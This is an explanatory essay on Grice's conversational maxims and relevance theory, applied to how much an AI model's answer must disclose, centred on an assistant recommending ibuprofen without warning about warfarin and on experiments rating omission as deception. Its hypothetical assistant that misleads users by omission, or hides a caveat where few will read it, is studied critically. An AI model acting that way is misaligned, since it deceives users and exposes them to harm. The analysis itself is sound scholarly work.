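# Relevance Theory and Grice's Maxims on What AI Answers Should Disclose

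## What are the two theories, and what question do they answer here?

Pragmatics is the study of how people work out what a speaker means, given the words and the setting. Two of its best-known theories concern what listeners expect of speakers. Paul Grice, a British philosopher, proposed that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means contributing what the conversation calls for. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson based their theory on relevance. In their sense, an utterance is more relevant the more a listener gains from it and the less effort it takes to understand. Someone who asks an AI assistant for advice and gets a short, correct answer will usually assume that nothing important is missing. Both theories bear on when the user is right to assume this, and on what the answer would have to contain for the assumption to be safe.

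### Decoding and inference

An old view of communication treats language as a code. The speaker turns a thought into sounds, and the listener, who has the same code, turns the sounds back into the thought. Sperber and Wilson (1995), in *Relevance*, trace this view back to Aristotle and argue that it is incomplete. Their sentence "Jones has bought the Times" can mean that Jones bought a copy of the newspaper or that he bought the company that publishes it. English grammar allows both meanings, but listeners settle on one, usually without noticing that they have made a choice. If someone asks them why, they give a brief argument, such as that the other reading could not be true or would not answer the question. "I'll come tomorrow" also expresses a different thought depending on who says it and on what day, and no rule of grammar identifies the speaker or the day.

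A listener decodes the words, then uses them and whatever else he knows to infer what the speaker meant. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, describe the result as a hypothesis that may well be false, though it is the best a rational hearer can do. Similarly, a listener who concludes that an answer is complete can reason well and still be wrong.

Listeners also infer things that the speaker hasn't said. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagined a driver beside a stranded car who tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. "There is a garage round the corner," the passer-by replies. The passer-by hasn't said whether the garage is open or has petrol to sell. The driver concludes that both are true, or at least likely enough, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without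 saying it and the listener works out from what was said and the context. A speaker can take an implicature back. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out, the passer-by could add "but I don't know whether it is open" without contradiction, and the driver would then no longer draw the conclusion.

### Where the theories came from

Grice (1913–1988) taught at Oxford until 1967, when he moved to the University of California, Berkeley. Early that year he set out his account of conversation in the William James Lectures at Harvard. He published rather little, and the lectures circulated for years in unauthorised manuscript. *Logic and Conversation*, which is drawn from them, was published in 1975, but the full lectures came out only after his death. Philosophers disagreed over whether "and", "or" and "if" mean more in English than the matching symbols do in logic.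 Grice suspected that the apparent extra meaning came from general conditions on conversation rather than from the words, and he developed his account to address this problem, not questions about advice or disclosure. He grouped the conditions under a Cooperative Principle, by which a contribution should be what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage, and a set of more specific maxims, including to be informative enough and to be relevant. He found the questions about relevance "exceedingly difficult" and left them for later work.

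Wilson, a linguist, wrote her doctoral dissertation at MIT on presupposition and meaning. Sperber, a social scientist, was dissatisfied with theories that treat culture as a system of signs. They met at Oxford in the mid-1960s. According to Sperber in Cognition and Culture's *Notes on relevance theory*, they decided ten years later to write a joint paper connecting semantics, pragmatics and rhetoric, which they expected to take a few months. The paper became a book, *Relevance*, published in 1986. For the second edition in 1995, they left the text almost unchanged and added a postface with revisions to the theory.

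Sperber and Wilson took from Grice the idea that the act of communicating creates expectations, which guide the listener to the speaker's meaning. Sperber recalls that they first suspected all the maxims could be reduced to relevance. They eventually dropped both the maxims and the Cooperative Principle. In their account, the expectations come from how human attention works. Anyone who addresses you is asking for your attention, and so implies that the message is worth it.

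Sperber and Wilson's main complaint about Grice's followers was that they explained interpretations only after the fact. Given the interpretation a listener reached, a Gricean can show how the maxims lead there, but Sperber and Wilson objected that nobody had shown why the same maxims would not justify some other interpretation just as well. This matters for disclosure because, if the maxims can be fitted to whatever a listener took for granted, they cannot show what he was entitled to take for granted. The objection is stronger against people who treat Grice's lectures as a finished theory than against Grice himself. Sperber has since described the lectures as a philosophical sketch that Grice never meant as a ready-made toolkit for an empirical science.

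### Lying, misleading and leaving something out

If the passer-by knows there is no garage round the corner, his reply is a lie, because he asserts something he believes to be false.

Now suppose that the garage exists but closed for good last year, and the passer-by knows this. The reply is still true, but it misleads the driver because it carries a false implicature. Grice's account allows for this, because what a speaker says may be true while what he implicates is false. Grice also remarks that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim will in some cases be liable to mislead.

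In another version of the story, the garage is open and has plenty of petrol, but a power line has fallen across the pavement on the way there, and the passer-by has just had to walk round it. He mentions only the garage. What he says is true, and so is the obvious implicature. But because he leaves out the power line, the driver falsely believes he can walk safely to the corner. The passer-by has misled him by omission, which means causing a false belief by leaving out something the listener was entitled to expect, while saying nothing false.

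The distinction between the closed garage and the fallen power line is not sharp, since someone could insist that the passer-by implicated that the way was safe. Grice's own gloss is that the garage is, or at least may be, open, "etc.", and the question of disclosure is more or less how much that "etc." covers. The distinction is still usable, because if the garage is closed, the remark has no point unless the driver takes it to be open. With the power line down, the remark still has a point, since there is petrol round the corner. The driver's false belief that the way is safe depends on a further assumption, that the passer-by would have mentioned a serious danger if he knew of one.

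The definition does not depend on motive. A passer-by who hid the danger and one who forgot to mention it both left the driver with the same false belief, although we would blame them very differently. This is useful for answers from an AI system, because we can ask whether an omission misled the user without first deciding whether the system intended anything.

### The disclosure baseline

That definition depends on the word "entitled". The driver cannot be entitled to everything the passer-by left out, because every speaker leaves out almost everything. The passer-by also didn't mention the name of the garage or the age of its pumps, and nobody would call those omissions misleading. We need a standard to distinguish them from the failure to mention the power line. This report calls that standard the disclosure baseline: the information a listener may assume an answer would have contained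 if that information were true and the speaker knew it.

The baseline works as a premise in an inference from silence. Let *q* be some piece of information that belongs to it.

1. If *q* were true and the speaker knew it, the answer would have contained *q*.
2. The answer does not contain *q*.
3. So either *q* is false or the speaker does not know it.

For information outside the baseline, step 1 fails, so silence is not evidence. A driver who isn't told the age of the pumps can't infer anything about it. An omission misleads when the listener had good grounds for step 1 but *q* was true and the speaker knew it. A listener can also be mistaken about step 1. If he expects a passer-by to warn him of every loose paving stone, he is responsible for his false belief about the pavement.

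Both theories contain the inference, though the term "disclosure baseline" comes from neither Grice nor Sperber and Wilson. Grice considers someone who reports that X went into a house yesterday and found a tortoise inside the front door. A listener would be surprised to learn later that the house was X's own. He would expect the speaker to specify whose house it was, and is likely to assume from the omission that the speaker was in no position to do so. Grice explains that listeners expect this detail, but not, say, the colour of the door, because ownership makes a large difference to what follows (a hole in my roof has other consequences for me than a hole in yours). A speaker often cannot foresee what his listener will do with a piece of information. The presumption that he should include a detail applies only when it would probably let the listener answer a considerable variety of further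 questions for himself.

In a smaller example from Wilson and Sperber, a woman tells someone that she has already written a third of her paper. The listener may reasonably take her to mean only a third, because she should have said so if she had written more.

### The ibuprofen example

A user with a sore back asks an AI assistant what to take. The assistant recommends ibuprofen: one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day, at least four hours apart, and no more than six tablets in 24 hours. The British NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* gives the same adult dose. The answer contains nothing false, but it leaves out one sentence: "Do not take it with a blood thinner such as warfarin, because the combination can cause serious bleeding." Such a sentence is a specific caveat, a qualification that names a condition under which following the answer would go wrong.

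The caveat is medically sound. Bleeding is the main side effect of warfarin, according to the NHS. The US FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, which lists backache among the drug's uses, warns that ibuprofen may cause stomach bleeding and that the chance is higher for people on a blood thinner. The label tells them to ask a doctor or pharmacist before using ibuprofen. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* tells patients to check before taking any new medicine and lists ibuprofen among those that affect warfarin. *Warfarin*, from Borth Surgery, a general practice in Wales, is stricter and tells patients not to take ibuprofen unless a professional has prescribed it. "Do not take it" is a little blunter than the FDA's wording and omits the exception for a prescription, but the difference is slight for someone choosing a painkiller based on a chatbot's answer.

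The stakes are how much the listener would lose by acting on the answer without the omitted information. They are high for a person on warfarin, who could easily avoid the loss by taking paracetamol, which the NHS considers safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain. By comparison, the caveat takes a few seconds to read.

This does not mean the assistant should pass on every warning. The FDA label lists six circumstances that make stomach bleeding more likely, two in which nobody should use the drug, eight that call for asking a doctor first, four that call for asking a doctor or pharmacist, and six that call for stopping. It also covers pregnancy, children and overdose. Several of these warnings concern serious harm too. Even the NHS, on its page for patients, tells readers that its list of side effects is incomplete and refers them to the leaflet. An assistant that recommends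 ibuprofen in three sentences has to omit most of these warnings, so it needs a better reason to include the warfarin caveat than that the caveat is true and medical.

The strength of its claim depends on who is asking and what else the answer contains. In the simplest version of the example, the user says in the question that they take warfarin. They will read an unqualified recommendation as meant for someone on warfarin, and they will expect the assistant to mention any danger in combining the two drugs. If it mentions none, their inference that the combination is safe is about as strong as an inference from silence can be.

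Suppose instead that the user has said nothing about medication. This is probably the most common case and certainly the hardest to judge. The NHS notes that most adults can use ibuprofen, so for most people who ask, the missing caveat would have changed nothing. But some of them take warfarin and did not mention it because they did not know it mattered. The assistant cannot identify these users from the question alone, just as Grice's speaker cannot foresee what use a listener will have for the information.

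The user might instead be a pharmacist who already knows about the interaction. The drug combination is just as dangerous, but omitting the caveat cannot mislead the pharmacist, because it creates no false belief. If the baseline depended only on the danger, the pharmacist would be as entitled to the caveat as anyone else. That conclusion seems wrong, or at least needs an argument.

In the remaining variant, the user has again said nothing about medication, and the assistant adds only "I am not a doctor". This is a generic disclaimer, meaning that it does not depend on the question. The assistant could attach the same words to advice about a rash or a broken toe. A user on warfarin learns that the advice is not a doctor's, which they presumably knew, but not that their other tablets matter. The disclaimer might still give them less reason to assume that the answer is complete. One could read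 it as a weak form of what Grice called opting out, which is making it plain that one will not cooperate as a maxim requires, although his own example, "my lips are sealed", is much more explicit.

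## What do Grice's maxims require an answer to include?

The Cooperative Principle, which ties each contribution to the accepted purpose of the exchange, was for Grice only a rough first approximation. A question may fix the purpose at the outset, or the purpose may develop as people talk. In casual conversation it can be so indefinite that speakers have a great deal of latitude. Under the principle, Grice set out more specific maxims in four categories, whose names echo Kant:

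- Quantity: be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

An assistant that leaves out the warfarin caveat breaks the first maxim of Quantity, but only if the purposes of the exchange required the caveat. It does not break the maxims of Quality, since it asserts nothing false. Grice illustrates Quantity with someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand him four, rather than two or six. He can count the screws, but someone who asks for advice usually cannot tell how many relevant facts there are, and has to trust the speaker to have given enough.

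### From silence to a conclusion

Take the user who mentions warfarin in the question and gets back only a recommendation of ibuprofen and a dose. In Grice's terms, the user can reason as follows:

1. The assistant is answering my question, and nothing suggests that it is not cooperating.
2. I said that I take warfarin, so if ibuprofen were dangerous with it, a cooperative answer would have to mention the danger.
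3. If there were such a danger, the assistant would know about it.
4. The answer mentions no danger.
5. So there is none.

Grice gives a similar pattern for working out any conversational implicature. The listener sees no reason to doubt that the speaker is observing the maxims, and asks what the speaker must think if he is observing them. The speaker could foresee this conclusion and did nothing to prevent it. Grice requires only that the speaker was willing to let the listener reach it, not that he wanted him to.

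If one of the steps fails, the listener draws a different conclusion from the same omission. In one of Grice's examples, A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A wants to visit his friend C if it is not too far out of the way. A asks where C lives. B, who knows that A needs a more specific answer, says, "Somewhere in the South of France." A can hardly conclude that C lives in no particular town, so he gives up the assumption that B knows which town.

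In another example, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job. The letter says that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The tutor must know more than that, and he could have declined to write if he didn't want to cooperate. The reader concludes that the tutor thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but doesn't want to write it down.

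Both listeners can tell that something is missing, because everyone lives somewhere and a reference for a philosophy job should mention philosophy. A user who has never heard of drug interactions has no such clue, so the recommendation looks complete to them and they go straight to step 5. Omissions are therefore most dangerous for the people who know least about the subject.

### Why quiet violations mislead

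Grice lists four ways a speaker may fail to fulfil a maxim. The speaker may violate it quietly, or may opt out, as with "my lips are sealed". The speaker may also face a clash, where fulfilling one maxim would break another, as B could not have named a town without saying something he lacked evidence for. Or the speaker may flout the maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the listener looks for a further meaning, as the tutor's reader does.

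Grice doesn't explain why quietly violating a maxim is liable to mislead, but we can infer the reason. A speaker who opts out warns the listener not to rely on the maxim, and when maxims clash, the listener can often see why the speaker broke one. When a speaker flouts a maxim, the violation is too obvious to miss. A speaker who quietly violates a maxim gives no sign of it, so the listener keeps assuming that the speaker is following the maxims and draws a false conclusion.

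An assistant could withhold a plain warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin in several of the ways Grice describes. If a user asks whether the two are safe together, the assistant might reply only that paracetamol is the usual choice for people on warfarin. This flouts a maxim, and most users would take the answer to be no. The assistant might instead opt out by saying that it does not advise on combining medicines. If the user mentioned an unnamed blood thinner, the assistant might lack the evidence to be specific and warn that some blood thinners are a problem with ibuprofen. After any of these replies, the user knows there is something to check, which they wouldn't know if the assistant simply recommended ibuprofen and gave a dose.

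### How much is too much

Two of the maxims might set an upper limit on what an answer should contain, and Grice had doubts about both.

Grice called the second maxim of Quantity disputable, because one could object that a speaker who says too much is only wasting time, not failing to cooperate. But he also pointed out that surplus information can raise side issues and mislead listeners who look for a particular point in it. Suppose A wants to know whether something is true, and B says that it is, that it is certain, and what the evidence is. If B seems to be rambling, A may begin to doubt that B is as sure as he claims. If B seems to be doing it on purpose, A may gather that the matter is controversial. A needless medical warning could have the same effect. A healthy user who reads a sentence about kidney disease may wonder what in their question prompted it.

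Grice also doubted the maxim because "Be relevant" might make it unnecessary. But "Be relevant" was the maxim he was least able to explain. He saw several unsolved problems with it, including what kinds of relevance there are, how the focus of relevance shifts during a conversation, and how speakers can legitimately change the subject. So Grice's account sets a lower limit on information and perhaps an upper one, and both depend on the purpose of the exchange.

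### What the maxims imply for the ibuprofen answer

The user who mentions warfarin is the easiest case, because they have in effect asked what someone on warfarin can take for a sore back. An answer that recommends ibuprofen without the caveat about taking it with warfarin is less informative than that question requires, however narrowly we describe the question's purpose, so the disclosure baseline includes the caveat.

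If the assistant knows that it is talking to a pharmacist, the caveat is probably outside the baseline. How informative a sentence is depends on what the listener already knows, and a pharmacist would learn nothing from the caveat. The exception is when the pharmacist asks for wording to pass on to patients, because the purpose of the exchange then includes telling patients what they need to know. An assistant that doesn't know who is asking can't assume that the person has professional knowledge.

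When the user has said nothing about medication, what the first maxim of Quantity requires depends on how one describes the "current purposes of the exchange". If the user wants the name of a painkiller, "ibuprofen" is enough, and the answer doesn't even need to include the dose. If the user wants to relieve the pain safely, leaving out a condition under which ibuprofen could cause serious bleeding breaks the maxim, because that information is part of what they asked for.

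The second description seems closer to what people want. Few people with a sore back would accept serious bleeding in exchange for relief, and they would be surprised to hear that the assistant had treated their question as a request for a drug's name. The same applies to Grice's example of mending a car. A helper who hands over exactly four screws while the jack is slipping has met the immediate need, but nobody would call him a good partner in mending the car. However, "safely" covers every serious warning on the ibuprofen label, so this description of the purpose brings in many other caveats besides the one about warfarin.

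Grice's discussion of unrequested details helps only a little in choosing which ones to include. His test is whether a detail would settle a considerable variety of further questions. A warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin does poorly on this test because it answers one question for a minority of users. It does better by his reason for the test, which is that some details make a large difference to what follows, as taking warfarin does to what may follow from taking ibuprofen. But Grice did not say how to weigh a rare, severe consequence against a common, trivial one.

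Adding "I am not a doctor" to the answer hardly counts as opting out, because an assistant that goes on to recommend a drug and a dose appears to be cooperating fully. The user might instead take the disclaimer as a hint that the assistant's knowledge is limited, which would weaken step 3. If the assistant knows about the interaction, the hint is itself misleading.

An explicit limit, such as "I haven't covered interactions with other medicines, so check those with a pharmacist", works better because it cancels the implicature. A user who reads it can no longer infer from silence that their tablets are safe with ibuprofen. However, it is nearly as long as the warfarin caveat and less useful to someone on warfarin.

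### Saying enough and being brief

One objection to Grice's maxims is that they offer no rule for cases where saying enough conflicts with being brief. In Grice's example of a clash, B lacks the evidence to give as much information as A needs. The outcome is clear because B doesn't know which town C lives in and should not invent one. Grice gives no similar example in which the speaker has plenty of evidence but too little space.

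Grice's maxim of brevity tells speakers to avoid *unnecessary* prolixity, so a defender could argue that it doesn't conflict with including caveats that the purpose of the exchange requires. The wording allows this reading, but someone still has to decide which caveats are required.

The maxims also do not consider how much harm an omission could do. Grice said that some maxims are less urgent than others, and that a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says something he believes to be false. But ranking types of failure does not show which omissions are worse, so it gives an assistant with room for one more sentence no reason to mention an interaction with warfarin rather than a mild stomach upset.

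Grice's maxims can partly account for the stakes of an answer, because the purpose of a conversation can include guiding action. Grice wrote the maxims as if the purpose of talk were the most effective exchange of information, then added that this was too narrow and that the scheme should also cover influencing or directing other people's actions. A recommendation to take a drug is meant to direct an action. If the action could cause serious harm, a speaker who shares the listener's purpose has reason to mention the danger, and more reason the worse the outcome would be.

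I think this reply succeeds against the claim that Grice's theory must ignore stakes, but it is less successful as a method for deciding what to include. Two people who disagree about the warfarin caveat can each describe the purpose of the exchange in a way that supports their own view, and Grice gives no way to choose between the descriptions. The word "accepted" in the Cooperative Principle limits these descriptions somewhat, because both parties must recognise the purpose. This would rule out an assistant's private aim of keeping its answers short.

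In 1984 the American linguist Laurence Horn tried to address the conflict by reducing all the maxims except Quality to two opposed principles, each limited by the other. Under his Q principle, a speaker should say as much as he can, so that the listener gets enough information. Under his R principle, the speaker should say no more than he must, which saves him effort.

Two of Grice's examples show how the Q and R principles work. "I broke a finger yesterday" normally conveys that the finger was the speaker's. The speaker says little and relies on the listener to assume the usual case, as the R principle allows. In the example of the tortoise in the house, the listener reasons by the Q principle that the speaker would have been more specific if he could.

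Horn's principles suggest a rule of thumb for advice, although Horn was not writing about advice. A speaker may leave out whatever the listener will fill in correctly, but should mention any exception to the usual case that the listener would miss. Under this rule, an answer can omit that ibuprofen tablets are for swallowing, but it should warn a user on warfarin, who will otherwise wrongly assume that ibuprofen is safe, as it usually is. The rule also favours a caveat for every other unusual condition that users are likely to overlook, and Horn's principles give no way to judge how large a risk must be to justify the extra words.

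### Testing omission as a form of deception

In 1992 the communication researcher Steven McCornack developed Grice's passing remark about quiet violations into a theory of deception called information manipulation theory. It defines a deceptive message as one that covertly violates one or more of the maxims. Such messages work because listeners still assume that the speaker is cooperating. A speaker can deceive by lying (which violates Quality), omitting information (Quantity), changing the subject (Relation), or being vague (Manner).

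*Deceptive and uncooperative verbal communication*, by Oswald, Maillat and de Saussure, describes how McCornack and his colleagues collected situations that tempt people to deceive and asked students to write what they would say in them. The replies contained violations of the maxims. The researchers also gave participants a hypothetical situation with one of five messages and asked them to rate how honest the message was. One message was fully honest, and each of the other four broke the maxims in one category.

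In *Nunch’i and Deception*, Kim (2008) compares the average honesty ratings from this first test, done in Michigan, with those from later studies, including his own in the United States and Korea. Ratings run from 1 (least honest) to 7 (most honest).

| Sample | Honest message | Omission | Vagueness | Change of subject | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (first test) | 5.47 | 4.20 | 3.43 | 2.93 | 1.74 |
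| Arizona | 5.41 | 4.51 | 3.92 | 3.25 | 1.82 |
| Hawaii | 5.46 | 3.85 | 3.67 | 3.43 | 2.13 |
| Hong Kong | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.61 | 3.50 | 3.34 |
| United States (2008) | 6.49 | 2.92 | 2.45 | 2.97 | 1.54 |
| Korea (2008) | 5.44 | 3.23 | 2.55 | 2.24 | 1.71 |

In the Michigan sample, leaving information out lowered the rating by 1.27 points relative to honesty, about a third of the 3.73-point drop for a falsehood. The drop for omission was statistically significant, but omission scored slightly above the midpoint of the scale. It was the mildest violation in every later sample except Kim's American one, where changing the subject scored 0.05 higher.

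An average near the midpoint could mean that most people found the omission somewhat dishonest, or that some thought it honest and others thought it deceptive. According to Kim, the communication researcher Timothy Levine found that individual ratings of omissions formed two separate peaks, whereas ratings of vague messages clustered around the middle. If the same holds for the Michigan figures, people disagree about whether an omission deceives at all, as one would expect if they have different views of what the listener was entitled to hear.

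The Hong Kong result supports the same conclusion. Participants rated the omission almost exactly as honest as the complete message. The researchers suggested that the omission was too slight for participants to see it as a violation, and participants who did see one tended to give lower honesty ratings. Grice's account also treats an omission as a failure only if the purpose of the exchange required the missing information.

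Kim's own study shows that judgments of honesty can depend on whether a violation is covert. A student has ignored a professor's email so that he could go on a trip, and the professor asks whether he got it. In one version, he replies that he checked on Friday afternoon and there was no message, which is true but hides the fact that he saw it that evening. In another, he answers with an awkward silence. Among Koreans, 20% of those who read the first reply called it honest, compared with 50% of those who read about the silence. Among Americans, the figures were 19% and 20%. Kim's explanation is that Koreans recognised the silence as an indirect way of conveying something, so it was not covert. However, the replies differ in more than openness, so other differences may have affected the ratings. Kim also warns that everyone judged an outright lie first, which may have made the other replies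 look worse and could help explain the low honesty ratings for omission.

Critics of McCornack's theory doubted that violating a maxim is what misleads people. Jacobs and colleagues (1996), in *Information Manipulation Theory*, repeated the experiment in Arizona and argued that deception works through false implicatures, which the theory leaves out. Gilbert (2012), in *I Never Said That!*, summarises their point that withholding something vital deceives listeners only if they infer something false from the omission. Otherwise, they just remain ignorant. McCornack and colleagues (1996), in *Speaking of Information Manipulation*, replied that the critics had misread Grice. They reanalysed the Arizona data and concluded that false implicatures could not be the only source of deception.

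On misleading by omission, the critics have the stronger argument. A user who infers that their other tablets must be safe because the answer doesn't mention them has a false belief, whereas a user who never wonders about those tablets, even after reading the answer, only lacks information. Both may end up bleeding, so the distinction matters more for deciding whether the answer misled them than whether it served them well.

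Oswald and colleagues raise two further problems. The theory offers no way to distinguish a covert violation from a mistake. This is a bigger problem for a theory of deception than for judging an AI system's answers, where an omission can mislead whatever its cause. They also argue that people can deceive without violating any maxim. On 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to a British minister, circulated a memo suggesting that it was a good day to "bury bad news". An announcement made that day could have been true, clear and complete and still have gone almost unnoticed. Similarly, an assistant could include the warfarin caveat but put it where few users will read it.

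These experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about disclosure. The participants judged the speaker knowing the whole truth, but a real listener knows only what the speaker tells him. The ratings measure how strongly informed observers disapprove of an omission, not how often omissions leave listeners with false beliefs. Newer work doesn't fill this gap. In *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), Morrison and colleagues tested a successor to McCornack's theory by analysing the content of deceptive messages. They found that falsehood was most common, followed by vagueness and then irrelevance, but they did not include omissions in this ranking.

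Observers' disapproval depends on the stakes, even though the stakes play no part in the maxims. In an experiment with 236 participants, researchers varied the type of deception and how serious its consequences were. When little was at stake, participants judged omissions less deceptive than false statements. The gap narrowed as the consequences became more serious, until participants judged the two equally deceptive.

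## What does relevance theory put in place of the maxims?

Grice told speakers to be relevant but did not define relevance. Sperber and Wilson started by defining it, and they applied their definition beyond conversation. A sight, a smell or a memory can also be relevant to someone, because people always have more to attend to than they can manage.

### Effect and effort

An input is relevant to a person if processing it has a positive cognitive effect. Such an effect is a worthwhile difference to the person's picture of the world, such as a true conclusion. Wilson and Sperber give the example of a passenger who sees his train arrive, looks at his watch, remembers the timetable and concludes that the train is late. This conclusion is a contextual implication, because it follows from what he sees together with what he already knows, but not from either alone. The sight may also strengthen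 his belief that the service is getting worse, or make him revise his plan to shop on the way to work. It is more relevant to him if the train is half an hour late than if it is a minute late, because he may then have to reorganise his day.

False conclusions don't count as positive effects. Sperber and Wilson imagine a jealous husband who overhears his wife arranging by phone to meet someone "at the usual place". In one version, he guesses correctly that she is talking to a man, but wrongly infers that she has a lover. They say his guess only seemed relevant. In another version, he guesses wrongly that she is talking to a man, but correctly infers that she has a lover, who is a woman. They count this guess as relevant, although it was false, because it led him to true beliefs.

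Processing effort is the perception, memory and inference a person uses to process an input. Other things being equal, an input's relevance increases with its positive cognitive effects and decreases with the effort it takes. Sperber and Wilson leave out the effort of registering a conclusion after reaching it. They argue that if this effort alone could cancel the benefit of the conclusion, thinking would never be worthwhile.

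Wilson and Sperber illustrate the definition with Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. She rings her host to ask what is for dinner, and he could truthfully give any of three answers:

- "We are serving meat."
- "We are serving chicken."
- "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46."

"Chicken" has more effect than "meat" because it lets Mary conclude everything she could from "meat", and also that the meal would set off her allergy. The third answer is logically equivalent to "chicken", because 7² − 3 is 46 and the host must therefore be serving chicken. But Mary has to do the arithmetic to find this out, so "chicken" takes less effort to understand.

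How relevant a sentence is depends on what the listener already knows. In another of Sperber and Wilson's examples, the listener knows that Susan has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and that two people who both have it should be warned against having children. He might hear "Susan, who has thalassemia, is getting married to Bill" or "Bill, who has thalassemia, is getting married to Susan". The sentences have the same length and structure, but only the second lets him conclude that the couple should be warned. If the speaker adds that 1967 was a great year for French wines, the listener has more to process but can conclude nothing more about the couple.

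### What a speaker promises by speaking

The theory has two principles. The first, the cognitive principle, is that "human cognition tends to be geared to the maximisation of relevance". Sperber and Wilson attribute this tendency to evolution rather than choice. In an example from Wilson and Sperber, most people notice glass breaking nearby, but they pay closer attention if they recognise the glass as their own.

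Other people can predict this tendency and make use of it. A guest who wants another drink might quietly leave an empty glass where the host will see it. The host may take the hint, but the guest has not openly communicated anything. A guest who waves the glass at the host, however, is asking for attention and wants the host to know it. Wilson and Sperber call such open acts ostensive, and utterances are the most familiar kind.

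Someone who openly asks for attention wants the audience to think that it will be repaid. This leads to the communicative principle, that every ostensive act conveys a presumption of its own optimal relevance. The presumption has two clauses:

1. The utterance is relevant enough to be worth the listener's processing effort.
2. It is the most relevant one compatible with the speaker's abilities and preferences.

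The second is the ability-and-preference clause, which limits what the speaker promises to what they are able and willing to say. The willingness limit is the more awkward of the two for disclosure.

This account doesn't require a speaker to be cooperative in Grice's sense, because even a selfish or deceptive speaker wants to be listened to and so conveys the same presumption. Sperber and Wilson present the communicative principle as a description of what every ostensive act conveys, whereas Grice's maxims are rules for speakers to follow. The presumption may be false, but the listener is still entitled to expect it to be true. The definition of misleading by omission depends on this kind of entitlement.

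Even a selfish speaker has reason to promise more than the bare minimum, because people are more likely to listen to and remember a message that interests them. Sperber and Wilson give the example of a woman who wants Peter to know that she will be out from 4 to 6. She could add that she will be at the Joneses', and even that she is going there to discuss the next meeting. Suppose all three versions are equally easy for her to say, and she doesn't mind what he knows. If Peter doesn't care where she is going, she should give only the times. If he cares where but not why, she should mention the Joneses, and if he cares about both, she should tell him everything. A speaker in her position should include an extra detail if it is worth more to the listener than the effort of processing it.

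### Learning from what was left out

The presumption also explains what listeners infer when a speaker could have said more. In the example of the woman who says she has already written a third of her paper, Wilson and Sperber suppose that she only wants to convey that she has started. Giving the fraction holds the listener's attention better, so she gives it. The listener can then reason:

1. "Two thirds" would have told me more for about the same effort.
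2. She knows how much she has written, and she seems willing to say.
3. So if she had written two thirds, she would have said so.
4. She said "a third", so she has written only a third.

This inference from silence defines the disclosure baseline, and it depends on the ability-and-preference clause. If the listener suspects the speaker is being modest about her progress, step 2 fails and he can't conclude that she has written only a third.

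The inference also depends on a revision that Sperber and Wilson made in 1995. In the 1986 version, the second clause covered only effort, so a listener could assume that the speaker had chosen the easiest way to convey whatever she wanted to convey. The listener could not have learned much from her omissions, because she might not have wanted to convey more. The revised clause also covers effect, so a listener may expect more information if it would be worth having and the speaker is able and willing to give it.

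Wilson and Sperber also propose a comprehension procedure for finding the intended meaning. A listener considers interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stops when one meets his expectations of relevance (or when he gives up). *Truthfulness and Relevance* (Wilson and Sperber, 2002) applies this to a conversation between neighbours. Alan invites Lisa to supper, and she replies, "No, thanks. I've eaten." Her second sentence is literally true if she has ever eaten anything, but this reading never occurs to Alan. He expects a reason for her refusal, and the first interpretation that provides one is that she has had supper this evening, so he accepts it and considers no others.

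A hearer can reasonably stop at the first satisfactory meaning because a speaker who wants to be understood will try to make the intended meaning the easiest to reach. If two meanings were equally satisfactory, Alan would have the extra work of choosing between them, and Lisa's reply would fall short of the presumption of relevance.

The procedure can also help explain why users overlook omissions in advice. Someone who asks what to take for a sore back expects the name of a painkiller they can take. An answer that recommends ibuprofen and gives a dose meets this expectation as soon as the user understands it to mean that ibuprofen is suitable for them. They then have no reason to consider whether the answer means only that ibuprofen is suitable for most people, but perhaps not for them.

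### How one principle covers four sets of maxims

Most of Grice's maxims have a counterpart in the presumption of optimal relevance. The ability-and-preference clause replaces the first maxim of Quantity, because it entitles the listener to any further information that would make the utterance more relevant and that the speaker is able and willing to provide. Processing effort replaces the second, because surplus information takes effort to process without a matching effect. It also replaces the maxims of Manner, because obscure, ambiguous, long-winded or disorderly sentences are harder to process. "Be relevant" is no longer a separate instruction, because effect and effort determine how relevant an utterance is.

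Combining the maxims in this way addresses the lack of a rule in Grice's account for when saying enough conflicts with being brief. Relevance theory covers both with one comparison. An extra sentence makes an answer more relevant if its effect outweighs the effort of reading it, and less relevant otherwise.

The maxims of Quality are different, because Wilson and Sperber do not try to derive Grice's maxim of truthfulness, "Do not say what you believe to be false". They argue that speakers are not bound by it, since people often say things that are strictly false without misleading anyone. For example, people say that a lecture starts at five o'clock when it will start a few minutes later, that Holland is flat, or that they need a Kleenex when any tissue would do. These remarks don't fit Grice's categories well. They are not quiet violations, because the speaker isn't trying to deceive anyone,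 or floutings, because listeners normally don't notice the falsehood.

Wilson and Sperber argue against weakening the maxim to require only approximate truth, because no single standard of precision would work in every case. A student who wants to know whether the lecture is at five or six will be satisfied with "five o'clock" even if it starts at ten past, but a radio technician preparing to broadcast it live will not. The direction of the error matters too. If the lecture starts at 4.50, the student will arrive late and feel misled, although the error is still only ten minutes. The Kleenex example is harder still to accommodate, because another brand of tissue is not even approximately a Kleenex.

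Wilson and Sperber argue that listeners accept a strictly false statement as long as the conclusions they bother to draw from it are true. An unfit cyclist who hears that Holland is flat concludes, correctly, that he won't have to ride up mountain roads. He doesn't also conclude that Holland has no hills at all, which is false, because nothing he cares about would follow from that. Listeners still expect true information, but they expect it in the conclusions they draw from an utterance rather than in its literal meaning. Researchers have tested this claim by asking strangers the time.

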